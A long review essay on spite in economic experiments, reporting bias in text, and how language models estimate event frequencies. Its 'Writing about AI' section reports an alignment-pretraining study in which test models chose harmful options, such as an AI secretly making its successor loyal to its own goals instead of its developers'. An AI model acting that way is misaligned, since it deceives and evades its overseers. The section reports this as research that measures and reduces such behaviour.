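Jeon and Mago (2026) report in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of such experiments, that 10% of Abbink and Herrmann's players destroyed another player's money when the victim would know who had done it, compared with 25.8% when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. Nobody could retaliate, so the difference suggests that some people hold back from spite only because it would be obvious who was responsible.

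### Price and observers

Raising the price of spite reduces it less than one might expect. In Zizzo and Oswald's game, players burned about as much at 10p per pound as at 2p, and noticeably less only at 25p. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. In games like those described so far, people destroyed money about six percentage points less often when it cost them something than when it was free, after allowing for other differences between the studies. The games differed too much to estimate the effect of particular prices.

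Across all 95 studies, people destroyed money in about 30% of their opportunities. That average is a poor estimate of how common spite is, because it includes games with unfair payoffs and "vendetta games", in which players retaliate against each other for many rounds. In vendetta games, people took 60% of their opportunities to do harm.

Karakostas and his colleagues also found no reliable difference between games in which victims could see who had harmed them and games in which they could not. This seems to contradict both of Abbink's experiments, but the studies differed in many other ways, which could easily obscure the effect. Abbink and his colleagues tested the effect better by varying the chance to hide within one experiment.

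Greater anonymity does not always make people more likely to destroy money, though. Jeon and Mago describe a study by Vorlaufer of 480 people in rural Namibia. When participants had to tell the experimenter their choice in person, 15.8% destroyed money. This rose to 29.8% when the experimenter could link choices to people but other participants could not, and fell to 19.4% when the experimenter could not either.

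People can also be more willing to destroy money when they share responsibility with a group that cannot see their choice. In *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024), Slovak students each received €10 and could pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of someone else's money. Of those who decided alone, 4% destroyed money despite knowing that the other person had not. In anonymous groups of three, where one member's choice was picked at random to count for everyone, 13% chose to destroy money. The share was 7% when members could see one another's choices, and 2% when they had to discuss the decision and agree.

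The game itself may encourage destruction by offering nothing else to do. In an experiment with 3,349 Slovak adults, Bauer and colleagues added an option to help the other person, and fewer people chose to harm than in a comparable sample playing the usual game. The other person also could not act in this version, so part of the drop may come from less fear of being harmed. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which giving people another activity also reduced destruction, which suggests that boredom plays a part. In everyday life, people usually have both a way to be kind and other things to do, as when an office worker decides whether to invite a colleague to lunch.

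### People expect more spite than they meet

Ibanez and Saadaoui had 172 people in Montpellier play the game in the table once, with victims able to see that their partner was responsible. Eighteen of them (10.46%) destroyed their partner's money, close to Abbink and Herrmann's 10%. The participants then guessed how many people in their session had done so, and could earn money for a correct guess. Their average guess was 22.85%, more than twice the true figure.

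The guesses varied widely around the mean of 22.85%. Sixty-five people guessed that nobody would destroy money, which was roughly right, since destruction was rare. The other 107 must have guessed, on average, that nearly four people in ten would do it.

The scale may explain some of the gap. If the true figure is one in ten, a guess can be too low by only one but too high by as many as nine, so careless guesses will raise the average. The 18 who destroyed money probably raised it as well, since they tended to expect more destruction than the others, but they can't account for the whole gap. Even if all 18 had guessed ten out of ten, the other 154 would still have expected about 14% on average. The question may also have raised the guesses, because an experimenter who offers people a way to harm each other seems to be hinting that some will use it.

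Ibanez and Saadaoui did not ask what their participants read, so their study cannot show whether the gap came from newspapers and crime novels, which describe so much malice. The participants could have learned to expect spite from their experience with colleagues and relatives, or from earlier experiments, in which nine out of ten of them had taken part. Pachur's work on causes of death is another reason for caution, because people's estimates did not simply follow the news. To show that text was responsible, researchers would have to give some people more accounts of malice to read than others and then compare their guesses.

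One part of the Montpellier experiment shows how easily such guesses can shift. Before playing, participants looked at 15 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral pictures. Those who saw pleasant pictures expected 19.67% of people to destroy money, while those who saw neutral ones expected 26.8%. Guesses after unpleasant pictures were lower than after neutral ones, but not reliably so. They should have been higher if gloomy material simply made people expect the worst of others.

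### Spite or fear?

Overestimating other people's spite can lead people to do harm. Ibanez and Saadaoui found that for each additional person out of ten whom a participant expected to destroy money, the participant was about five percentage points more likely to do it too. Participants who expected more destruction may have been retaliating in advance. But the causation could also run the other way. Spiteful people may assume that everyone else is spiteful, and people who had just destroyed a stranger's money had a reason to say that others would do the same.

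The Slovak students provide better evidence because they made three choices: one knowing that the other person had left their money alone, one knowing that the other person had destroyed it, and one without knowing which. When they knew their money had been left alone, they destroyed the other person's in 4% of cases. The average over all three choices was 20%, so the average over the other two must have been about 28%. Much of what looks like spite in the usual game therefore depends on what people think the other person has done.

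Experimenters can also remove fear by making one player powerless. Jeon and Mago report that about half the players in an experiment by Simunovic and colleagues attacked when either side could strike first, but only 4% did when the other side could not strike. In a similar game by Abbink and de Haan, nobody attacked a powerless opponent. Other studies of powerless victims found rates of about 11% and 15.5%. A reasonable estimate is that between none and one in six people will harm a stranger in such a game when they have nothing to gain or fear.

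### When harm is free and invisible

In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) tested how far people go when spite costs nothing and the victim can't detect it. They ran auctions with three bidders in which the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Suppose the first bids are 100, 60 and 40. The experimenters announce the top bid of 100 and ask everyone for a final bid. If nobody changes their bid, the winner pays 60. But the person who bid 60 can now safely raise their bid to 99. They still won't win or pay anything, but the winner will have to pay 99.

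Losing bidders didn't need to win, because they could buy an identical item at a fixed price afterwards. Bidders also didn't know the second-highest first bid, so a winner who paid a high price could not tell whether honest competition or spite had raised it.

In nearly 70% of the choices, bidders either left their bid alone or raised it as far as they could without winning. Of 45 people who had the opportunity, five did the maximum harm every time and six never did any. Most of the others were less consistent, but 13 chose the maximum at least half the time and 14 chose no harm at least half the time. The amount of money at stake for the victim made no detectable difference.

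Spite is hard to identify in auctions because people normally raise their bids anyway. Karakostas and his colleagues left this kind of auction out of their analysis because people overbid for many reasons, including mistakes. Kimbrough and Reiss avoided some of these problems by announcing the top bid. They also argue that careless bidders would have spread their bids over the whole range instead of bunching just below the top. That is a fair reply, but someone who merely liked to come close to winning would also have bid 99.

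### Punishing generous people

Some people pay to harm those who have been helpful. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund, which benefits everyone, including those who gave nothing. Members can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Many punish those who gave little, but some punish those who gave a lot. Kimbrough and Reiss note that experimenters have found this second kind, called antisocial punishment, in a broad range of cultures.

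People who pay to hurt another player may have motives other than pure spite. As Bauer and colleagues point out, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that some players paid to hurt people they expected to punish them. Others may believe that they are enforcing a rule. In an experiment by Abbink and colleagues, contributing to the fund left the group worse off, but most people still thought it wrong not to contribute. Players punished those who kept their money, even though keeping it was better for the group, and probably thought they were right to do so. For this reason, Karakostas and colleagues excluded public goods games with a single round of punishment. They included games in which people could punish their punishers, and in those games people did harm in 14% of their opportunities.

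Rates of destruction also differ by region. In the full set of 95 studies, after allowing for differences in design, people in the Americas destroyed money about 10 percentage points less often than people in Europe, and people in Asia and the Pacific about 13 points less often. The gaps were smaller and not statistically reliable when Karakostas and his colleagues looked only at money-burning games and their equal-money versions.

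Comparisons within one country avoid some of the problems of comparing different studies. Prediger and colleagues, whose work Jeon and Mago describe, had livestock herders in southern Namibia play a game in which they could destroy another player's money. Among herders from areas with poor grazing, 40% did so, compared with 23.3% of those from areas with better grazing and a similar culture and politics. Prediger and colleagues attribute the difference to scarcity and competition. Because rates can differ this much between similar groups in one country, a base rate from students in Tilburg or Montpellier may be wrong for other groups, including the people whose writing ends up on the web.

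### Burning the earnings of people who used a language model

People destroy more money when they disapprove of how someone earned it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people earned a £1 bonus by counting small pictures in five puzzles. Some of them could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. The researchers then gave 491 British adults 40p each and let them spend any of it to reduce these bonuses. Each 1p spent destroyed 5p.

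| What the target had done | Average share of the bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| Had no access to the model | 9.8% |
| Had access but never used it | 9.7% |
| Used it for one puzzle | 13.7% |
| Used it for three puzzles | 24.6% |
| Used it for all five puzzles | 35.8% |
| Claimed never to have used it | 11.5% |
| Claimed to have used it for all five | 32.3% |

People who only said they hadn't used the model lost a little more money than people who visibly hadn't, presumably because some participants didn't believe them.

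The 9.8% is the average share of the money that participants destroyed, whereas the 10.46% in Montpellier is the share of people who destroyed any money. An average of 9.8% could mean that about one person in ten destroyed everything or that about one in five destroyed half. When the other person had no access to the model, at least half the participants destroyed none of that person's bonus.

The extra 26 percentage points for people who relied on the model entirely are better evidence of punishment than of spite. Participants judged heavy users lazier and less competent, and those who held this view destroyed more of the heavy users' money. The amounts may also be too high, because each participant had to say what they would do in 13 cases, only one of which would count. Karakostas and his colleagues found that people destroy more when researchers collect decisions this way.

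### How often does life offer the chance?

All these rates are shares of the opportunities that an experimenter created, whereas a count of spite in text is usually divided by the number of words. To convert one into the other, we would need to know how often ordinary life gives people a chance to hurt someone at a small loss to themselves, and none of these experiments measured that.

Suppose that people take one in ten of their chances to be spiteful, and that a city has 100,000 inhabitants. If each of them gets two chances a year, they will commit 20,000 spiteful acts:

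100,000 × 2 × 0.1 = 20,000

If each of them gets two chances a day, or 730 a year, they will commit 7.3 million:

100,000 × 730 × 0.1 = 7,300,000

Suppose also that the city's newspapers and forums publish 100 million words a year and mention 1,000 spiteful acts, or ten per million words. The reporting rate is one mention for every 20 acts in the first case and one for every 7,300 in the second. An experimenter would find 10% in both cases, and someone who searched the city's text would find 1,000 mentions in both, even though the second case has 365 times as many spiteful acts.

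It isn't clear what counts as an opportunity to harm someone. Anyone with a key could scratch every parked car they walk past, but hardly anyone thinks of it. If each car counts as an opportunity, people take far fewer than one in ten. The players in Montpellier could not overlook their opportunity, because the experimenter presented it and waited for an answer. The American diary study came closer to counting opportunities in daily life, since it included times when people could have argued but didn't. But it counted only the opportunities that people noticed, and most arguments aren't spiteful.

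People also have some control over how many chances they get to be spiteful. Suppose that ten people in a group of 100 take every chance and the other 90 take none. If everyone gets two chances a year, there will be 20 spiteful acts. But if the ten seek out chances and find 20 each, there will be 200. Multiplying the group's total number of chances, now 380, by the 10% rate from a laboratory would predict only 38. The prediction would instead be too high if the ten had such a bad reputation that everyone else avoided them.

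## What language models learn about how often things happen

Researchers running a money-burning experiment can count the people who decline to do harm, but a language model learns from text, which rarely mentions them. A model could therefore rate murder as more common than breathing, and in 2020 two researchers found models whose word scores seemed to fit this pattern. Later tests gave more varied results, depending on the model, the subject and how researchers asked the question.

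### Copying, correcting and amplifying

During training, a model gives a probability to every word that could come next, and the training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. Suppose "The man was" appears 1,000 times in a corpus, 800 times before "murdered" and 200 times before "breathing". If the model gives "murdered" a probability of q and "breathing" the rest, its average penalty is

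−0.8 × ln(q) − 0.2 × ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = 0.8. A model that has learned this phrase perfectly therefore copies the skew. It isn't making a mistake, because training rewards it for predicting what people write and not what men do.

The same model could still correct the skew when asked directly. The corpus may also contain a nursing manual that gives normal breathing rates, a story about a diver holding her breath and an official table of homicides. A model that combines this evidence can answer that people breathe constantly and seldom murder anyone, even though "The man was breathing" is a rare phrase.

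A model can also amplify the skew. It can't store every phrase separately, so it fills gaps from similar text. If "the person is" appears mostly in police reports, the model may favour words such as "missing" and "dead" even in a sentence about someone's lunch. A program that always chooses the most probable word also increases the skew. In the example above, it will write "murdered" 100% of the time instead of 80%.

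### Murder and breathing in three early models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of text with reality on BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word anywhere in a sentence, and on GPT-2, which predicts the next word. All three models are tiny by current standards.

Shwartz and Choi chose about twenty things that people do or that happen to them, and used American statistics to estimate how often each occurs in an average lifetime. A person takes about 660 million breaths and dies once. Since about one death in 229 is a murder, the average person is the victim of 0.004 murders. They then converted each figure to a share of the total.

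They took the share in text from the same Google n-gram counts that Gordon and Van Durme used, looking for verbs after "person is". They then gave the models short sentences to complete, such as "The person is" and "People are", and recorded the highest score for each verb. Finally, they rescaled each model's scores to add up to 1, as the real shares do.

| Event | Real share | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
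|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.53 | 0.092 | 0.17 | 0.0087 | 0.0057 |
| Breathing | 0.24 | 0.0035 | 0.020 | 0.0081 | 0.00029 |
| Eating | 0.000032 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.0015 |
| Dying | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.16 | 0.037 | 0.17 | 0.014 |
| Being arrested | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.051 | 0.0052 | 0.099 | 0.0025 |
| Being murdered | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.079 | 0.0013 |

The real share of murder is less than two in a trillion, but its share is 3% in web text and nearly 8% in RoBERTa's estimates. Even GPT-2's estimate is more than 800 million times too high.

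Shwartz and Choi summed up each column with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far an estimated set of shares is from the real one:

divergence = the sum, over all events, of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is an event's real share and q is its estimated share. The divergence is zero if the two sets match. It came to 2.94 for web text, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. Because all three models were further from reality than the text counts, Shwartz and Choi concluded that models amplify reporting bias.

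These totals show little about murder. The formula multiplies each term by the event's real share, so murder contributes almost nothing, while breathing alone contributes about 1.0 to the figure for web text and 1.6 to the figure for GPT-2. The divergence therefore mainly measures how much each source underrepresents thinking, breathing and blinking. The figure for BERT is also doubtful, because the shares in the paper's appendix imply a divergence below 2, which would put BERT closer to reality than the text whose bias it is supposed to have amplified.

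A simpler test is to divide each source's share for murder by its share for breathing, because the result doesn't depend on the other events in the list. Murder scores 8.5 times as high as breathing in web text, 9.7 times in RoBERTa, 4.6 times in GPT-2 and 2.5 times in BERT. RoBERTa therefore amplified the skew slightly, while GPT-2 and BERT reduced it, though murder still scored higher than breathing in both. GPT-2's low figure for murder is mostly a side effect of the rescaling. Its scores for the 20 events in the appendix table add up to only about 4% of the total, and the other 96% probably went to words for talking, such as "said", which the researchers also counted.

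Some of the inputs are rough. The murder row includes the word "killed", which also covers accidents and wars. The real-world figure for arrests, 0.03 per lifetime, seems to be a rate for a single year. Correcting these errors would make little difference to billionfold gaps.

A more serious problem is that a model's scores are neither frequencies nor probabilities of events, as Shwartz and Choi themselves say, although people often use them as a sign of what is plausible. A high score for "murdered" after "The person is" may be an accurate prediction of what people write. The experiment is good evidence that people shouldn't use such scores to estimate how often events happen, but it doesn't show what a model would answer if someone asked how often people are murdered.

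The models also sometimes gave ordinary events strange endings. Given a prompt about a man turning on a tap, the largest version of GPT-2 produced one ending in which water gushed out of the sink and another in which his blood sprayed everywhere. Shwartz and Choi also tested how well several models could choose the more plausible of two causes or outcomes. The best was right 61% of the time, compared with 55% for a program that always gave the more common answer.

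Gordon and Van Durme suggested using sentences that reveal what people expect, such as one saying that Sally crashed her car but wasn't hurt. Adding sentences of this form made four of the five models less accurate. The models responded to related words and often overlooked "not". For instance, they rated it plausible that someone ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water.

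### Bananas and larger models

Reporting bias is easier to study for colour than for murder because people can say what colour most bananas are. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". For *The World of an Octopus*, Cory Paik and his colleagues had online workers rate how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with text counts and models' predictions.

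For the 198 objects with one typical colour, the colour writers mentioned most often was correct only 43.9% of the time. The best version of RoBERTa scored 42.9% and the best version of GPT-2 scored 40.4%. Models also trained on images were less affected by the bias but still showed it.

A year later, Liu and colleagues tested much larger models on the same objects. They asked each model to complete a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", either with no examples or after five completed examples. The table shows the results for objects with one typical colour. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The sizes for GPT-3 are estimates from outside OpenAI.

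| Source | Parameters | Correct with no examples | Correct after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text counts | – | 43.9% | – |
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, second largest | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, middle | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

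The largest models were right nearly twice as often as counts from the text were. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors made by the largest PaLM model and found only one clear mistake, involving a red picnic basket. The others came from ambiguous questions or flaws in the dataset.

From the second-largest version of GPT-3 to the largest, the correlation between the model's answers and people's ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.62, while the correlation with text counts fell from 0.57 to 0.56. If the larger model had only memorised phrases better, its answers should have moved closer to the text counts.

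Adding five examples also raised the largest PaLM's score from 53% to 81%. Five coloured objects can't have taught it the colours of nearly 200 others, so the examples probably made clear what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Some of the apparent bias in tests without examples may therefore come from how researchers asked the question.

Liu and colleagues offered only tentative explanations. Their text counts include only colours directly before a noun, as in "yellow banana", but a book may say that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. The larger models may have been better at learning from such passages. They may also have learned that "most" calls for a typical colour. Either way, the text contained more information about bananas than the phrase counts did.

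### Impossible and unlikely events

Spite and revenge are things people sometimes do, unlike the colour of a banana, which is a fixed fact about a kind of thing. *Event knowledge in large language models* describes a more relevant test. Carina Kauf, Anna Ivanova and their colleagues paired sentences that used the same words in a different order, and checked which one a model gave the higher probability. In some pairs, one sentence described an impossible event, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, it described an unlikely one, as in "The boy tutored the nanny".

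Five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, scored the sensible sentence above the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs, but scored the likely sentence above the unlikely one in only 74% to 84%. Guessing would get 50%. People's average ratings were right for 100% of the first kind of pair and 95% of the second. Larger models did better on the unlikely events but still did worse than people.

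This is a reason to doubt that a model's word probabilities can give accurate rates, because deciding whether nannies tutor boys more often than boys tutor nannies is much easier than estimating how often either happens. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) likewise concludes that models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

However, a model may contain better information than its word probabilities suggest. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used sets of sentences in which someone chills a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (nonsense). A model represents each sentence internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated the average difference between the lists for two kinds of sentence, such as probable and improbable, and used it to classify new sentences. In models with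 at least two billion parameters, this worked as well as comparing the sentences' probabilities, and sometimes far better.

The probability of a sentence depends on more than the plausibility of the event. One of the study's datasets includes the sentence "The scientific research was funded by the microscope". Because "microscope" fits the topic, it can be a more probable word there than "traveler", even though a traveler could conceivably fund research and a microscope could not. Low scores on tests like Kauf's may therefore understate what the models have learned. But sorting events into probable and improbable is still far from estimating rates. For example, murder and winning a lottery are both improbable, and the categories don't show which is more common.

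### Details that captions leave out

Size helped much less with the details that Kamath and colleagues found missing from image captions: where objects are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after.

Researchers compared 32 versions of one kind of model that learns from images and their captions, varying the model's size and the amount of training data. Larger models and more data did not help with location. They helped so little with absence, such as recognising that a car is not red, that no practical amount of computing would have brought the models up to human level. On absence, the models chose the right one of four captions only about 12% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, because they tended to ignore "not". Counting, the skill that appeared most often in the captions, improved slowly with scale.

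Asking people for the missing details worked much better. With ordinary instructions, only 2 of 100 captions truly expressed an absence and 2 expressed a before-or-after relation. When Kamath and colleagues asked for these details directly, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking for longer captions did not have this effect, since people wrote more of what they would have mentioned anyway.

In a small follow-up experiment, the researchers trained an existing model further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data instead raised it only to 50.7%. The gain is modest, and they did not have the resources to build a full training set this way.

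Several commercial models did well without this help. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on location and 97% on before and after, but only 64.7% on absence. The companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether size helped or whether the companies had paid for the missing descriptions. All the commercial models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

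### Why colour was easier

Kamath and colleagues point out that a colour looks much the same on different objects, so a model that has learned "black" from shoes can apply it to a horse. "Before" is harder, because the moment before a football match looks nothing like the moment before an exam.

The missing information also has to be somewhere in the training data. Writers seldom put "yellow" before "banana", but they state or imply elsewhere that bananas are yellow, and a large model can learn it from those passages. If almost no caption mentions what is absent from a photograph, a larger model can learn little more about such absences than a smaller one.

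The studies also used different prompts. Shwartz and Choi had models complete a bare sentence about a person, which encourages them to produce whatever people tend to write. Liu and colleagues often gave examples, and they asked for the colour of "most" bananas, which specifies the typical colour.

A model could learn the homicide rate well even from text that greatly over-reports homicide, because governments publish the rate and people repeat it. No government publishes how often people leave a colleague out of a lunch invitation, so a model would have to infer that from stories and complaints, which are subject to reporting bias. This is only a prediction, and testing it would require a reliable count of such snubs.

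### Tests of newer models

Shwartz and Choi tested three small models that completed sentences, so their result is not direct evidence about current models, which answer questions and have gone through a great deal of further training. No one seems to have published a test that compares measured rates of murder, revenge and favours with current models' estimates, though a few recent studies come close.

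*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests how accurately models estimate the distribution of traits in real populations, such as how common diabetes is in different groups. It describes the performance of the models of the time as "quite poor". Training on text therefore doesn't automatically give a model accurate base rates, even for conditions that officials measure. The result isn't evidence that models overestimate how often dramatic things happen, and newer models may do better.

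In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), Abassy, Feng and colleagues asked 12 models, including two from 2026, how common various properties are, such as how likely a duck is to lay eggs. Averaged over groups of similar models, the ratings correlated closely with people's (0.79 to 0.87). But the people were also estimating, so a model that matches them may share their mistakes.

The same study tested whether models give extra weight to striking facts. People accept the statement "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do, and some psychologists think this is because malaria is dangerous. The models rated such facts as striking, but this had little effect on which statements they accepted. If newsworthy subjects dominated everything models learn from text, one would expect a larger effect. But accepting a statement is different from estimating a rate, and the statements were about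 kinds such as ducks and mosquitoes, not about how often people hurt each other.

Models also disagree about everyday behaviour. *OptimismBench* (2026) found a gap of 30 percentage points between the answers of GPT-5.4-mini, which was optimistic, and a version of Claude Sonnet, which was pessimistic, to questions such as whether someone will keep up an exercise routine. The subject of the question explained only 1.4% of the variation in bias, and most of the variation depended on the model. Companies train their models on broadly similar web text, so differences this large suggest that later training and other choices by developers matter a lot. At least one of the two models must be far from the real rates, but nobody can tell which without knowing those rates.

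*Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) compares models' judgements of neighbourhood safety with police records from Chicago and Los Angeles. The Chicago records include 393,927 violent incidents between January 2020 and April 2025. Because the study compares neighbourhoods only within each city, it can test whether a model ranks them correctly, but not whether the model exaggerates violence overall. The police records also leave out the many assaults that nobody reports.

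### Writing about AI and the behaviour of AI

A model could behave well or badly whether or not its estimates of these rates are accurate. *Alignment Pretraining* provides the best evidence that descriptions of behaviour in training text can change a model's own behaviour. Cameron Tice and his colleagues trained models from scratch and varied what the text said about AI.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most writing about AI. For two more, they added invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the text. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well in similar situations.

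The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting. In one, the AI could secretly make its successor loyal to the AI's goals instead of the developers'. The invented documents covered the same kinds of situation as 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents and tested whether the effect would carry over to new kinds of situation.

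| Training text | Bad choices, situations with matching documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while those about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not. After further training to make the models safe and helpful, the model trained with the documents about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that further training may correct bad behaviour more easily if a model's earlier training included many examples of it. The benefit of the documents about good behaviour lasted, and when the instructions also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the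 model trained with these documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

The timing of the good documents mattered as well as their quantity, so the results don't support a simple rule that a model misbehaves as often as its training text describes misbehaviour. Adding the documents only near the end of the initial training, with about a tenth as many tokens, worked almost as well as spreading them throughout. Their content may have mattered too, since many described an AI considering the harmful action and explained why it chose otherwise. A count of good and bad acts would not include that reasoning.

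The experiment is limited because the models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is a weak test of what a model would do with real power. The documents were also about AI systems, and the models answered as AI systems, so the results do not show that reading about spiteful people will make a model spiteful.

### Models in punishment games

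Researchers have also had models play games that economists use to study people. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) let models pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate, either with the model or with someone else. They ran each game 100 times per model. The table shows three pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same company. The second model in each pair works through a problem step by step before answering.

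| Model | Punished a player who had wronged it | Punished a player who had wronged someone else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 100% |

In the same game, one model punished 4% of the time and another every time, though both had learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Step-by-step reasoning made models less cooperative in every model family Li and Shirado tested, but its effect on punishment varied. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models tend to free-ride on other players' contributions in a public goods game.

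Punishing players who refuse to cooperate isn't good evidence of spite. Antisocial punishment, which targets generous players, is more worrying. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked for it in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from one developer.

Four copies of a model played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and could punish another player by spending one token to take three of theirs. Teo calculated how much more punishment players received for each extra token they had contributed. The result is positive if generous players received more punishment and negative if stingy players did.

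| Parameters | All rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Three of the six model sizes punished generous players more over the whole game. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no pattern, and the largest punished stingy players more. The 7-billion-parameter model's pattern in the first round was the opposite of its pattern over the whole game. The results also changed a lot when Teo changed the wording, such as by calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" while keeping its cost and effect the same. Teo therefore treats the finding as secondary and in need of replication.

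Unlike some people in these games, the models showed no sign of retaliating. The punishment a copy received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). The option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiments, but lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens.

Teo compared models of different sizes from a single family to keep differences in training text out of the comparison. The model of one size mostly punished the generous, and the model of another mostly punished the stingy. The share of the training text that describes people punishing generosity therefore can't by itself have determined how often the models did so. The program that parsed the models' answers counted any it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish, so the models may have punished more than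 Teo recorded, but that can't easily explain why the two sizes differed in whom they mostly punished.

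## Estimating the rate of spite from a training corpus

To estimate from a training corpus how often people act out of spite, someone would have to count the spiteful acts it mentions, subtract those that never happened, and divide the rest by a reporting rate. Nobody seems to have done even the first step. Researchers have measured how much of a corpus is hostile or harmful, which is different from how much of it describes spite.

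### Toxic pages and pages about violence

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, examined a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Common Crawl is a largely unfiltered archive of the web, and the other two are filtered collections made from it. The language model GPT-4o labelled a page "toxic" if it promoted harm and "topical" if it discussed harm without promoting it, as an encyclopedia article about riots does.

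| Collection | Hate and violence, toxic | Hate and violence, topical | All harms, toxic | All harms, topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

The last two columns also include sexual content, misinformation, crime and self-harm. Sexual content accounts for more than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl, so the 4.1% total is a poor measure of malice. In all three collections, pages that discuss hatred or violence outnumber pages that promote it by at least six to one.

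The model had trouble telling these two kinds of page apart. On 491 test pages labelled by experts, 73% of the pages it called toxic for hate or violence really were, and it found 61% of all such pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that merely report a hateful statement or a violent incident. The 73% may be too high for the web as a whole, because about one in eleven test pages promoted hate or violence, compared with one in several hundred web pages. When something is rarer, a larger share of the pages a classifier flags tends to be false alarms.

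False alarms greatly inflated a more recent count. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used a classifier to score documents from Dolma 3, an open training corpus, from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful). The classifier gave 4.7% of the documents a score of 3 or more, which the paper treated as harmful. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, then rescored a sample. Of the 975 documents it checked that had a score of 5, it confirmed the score for only 2.7% and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were website registration records, chemical safety sheets and source code. Opus also lowered 85% of the scores of 3 and 98% of the scores of 4 that it checked.

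If the sample was typical, the harmful share was somewhere between 0.5% and 1.8%. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 had gone to 2.7%, 1.0% and 1.0% of the documents. Counting only the scores that did not fall gives

0.15 × 2.7% + 0.02 × 1.0% + 0.027 × 1.0% ≈ 0.5%

But a score of 4 may have fallen only to 3, which still counts as harmful, and up to 39% of the documents with a score of 5 may have been harmful too. Including all of these gives

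0.15 × 2.7% + 1.0% + 0.39 × 1.0% ≈ 1.8%

Neither figure includes harmful documents that the classifier had scored below 3, because the audit did not look for them.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025), which introduced this scoring system, scored each document in two ways and kept the higher score, so as to miss as little harmful text as possible. A developer who is removing harmful text can accept losing some safety sheets, but someone estimating how much harmful text there is has to account for the sheets that were wrongly flagged.

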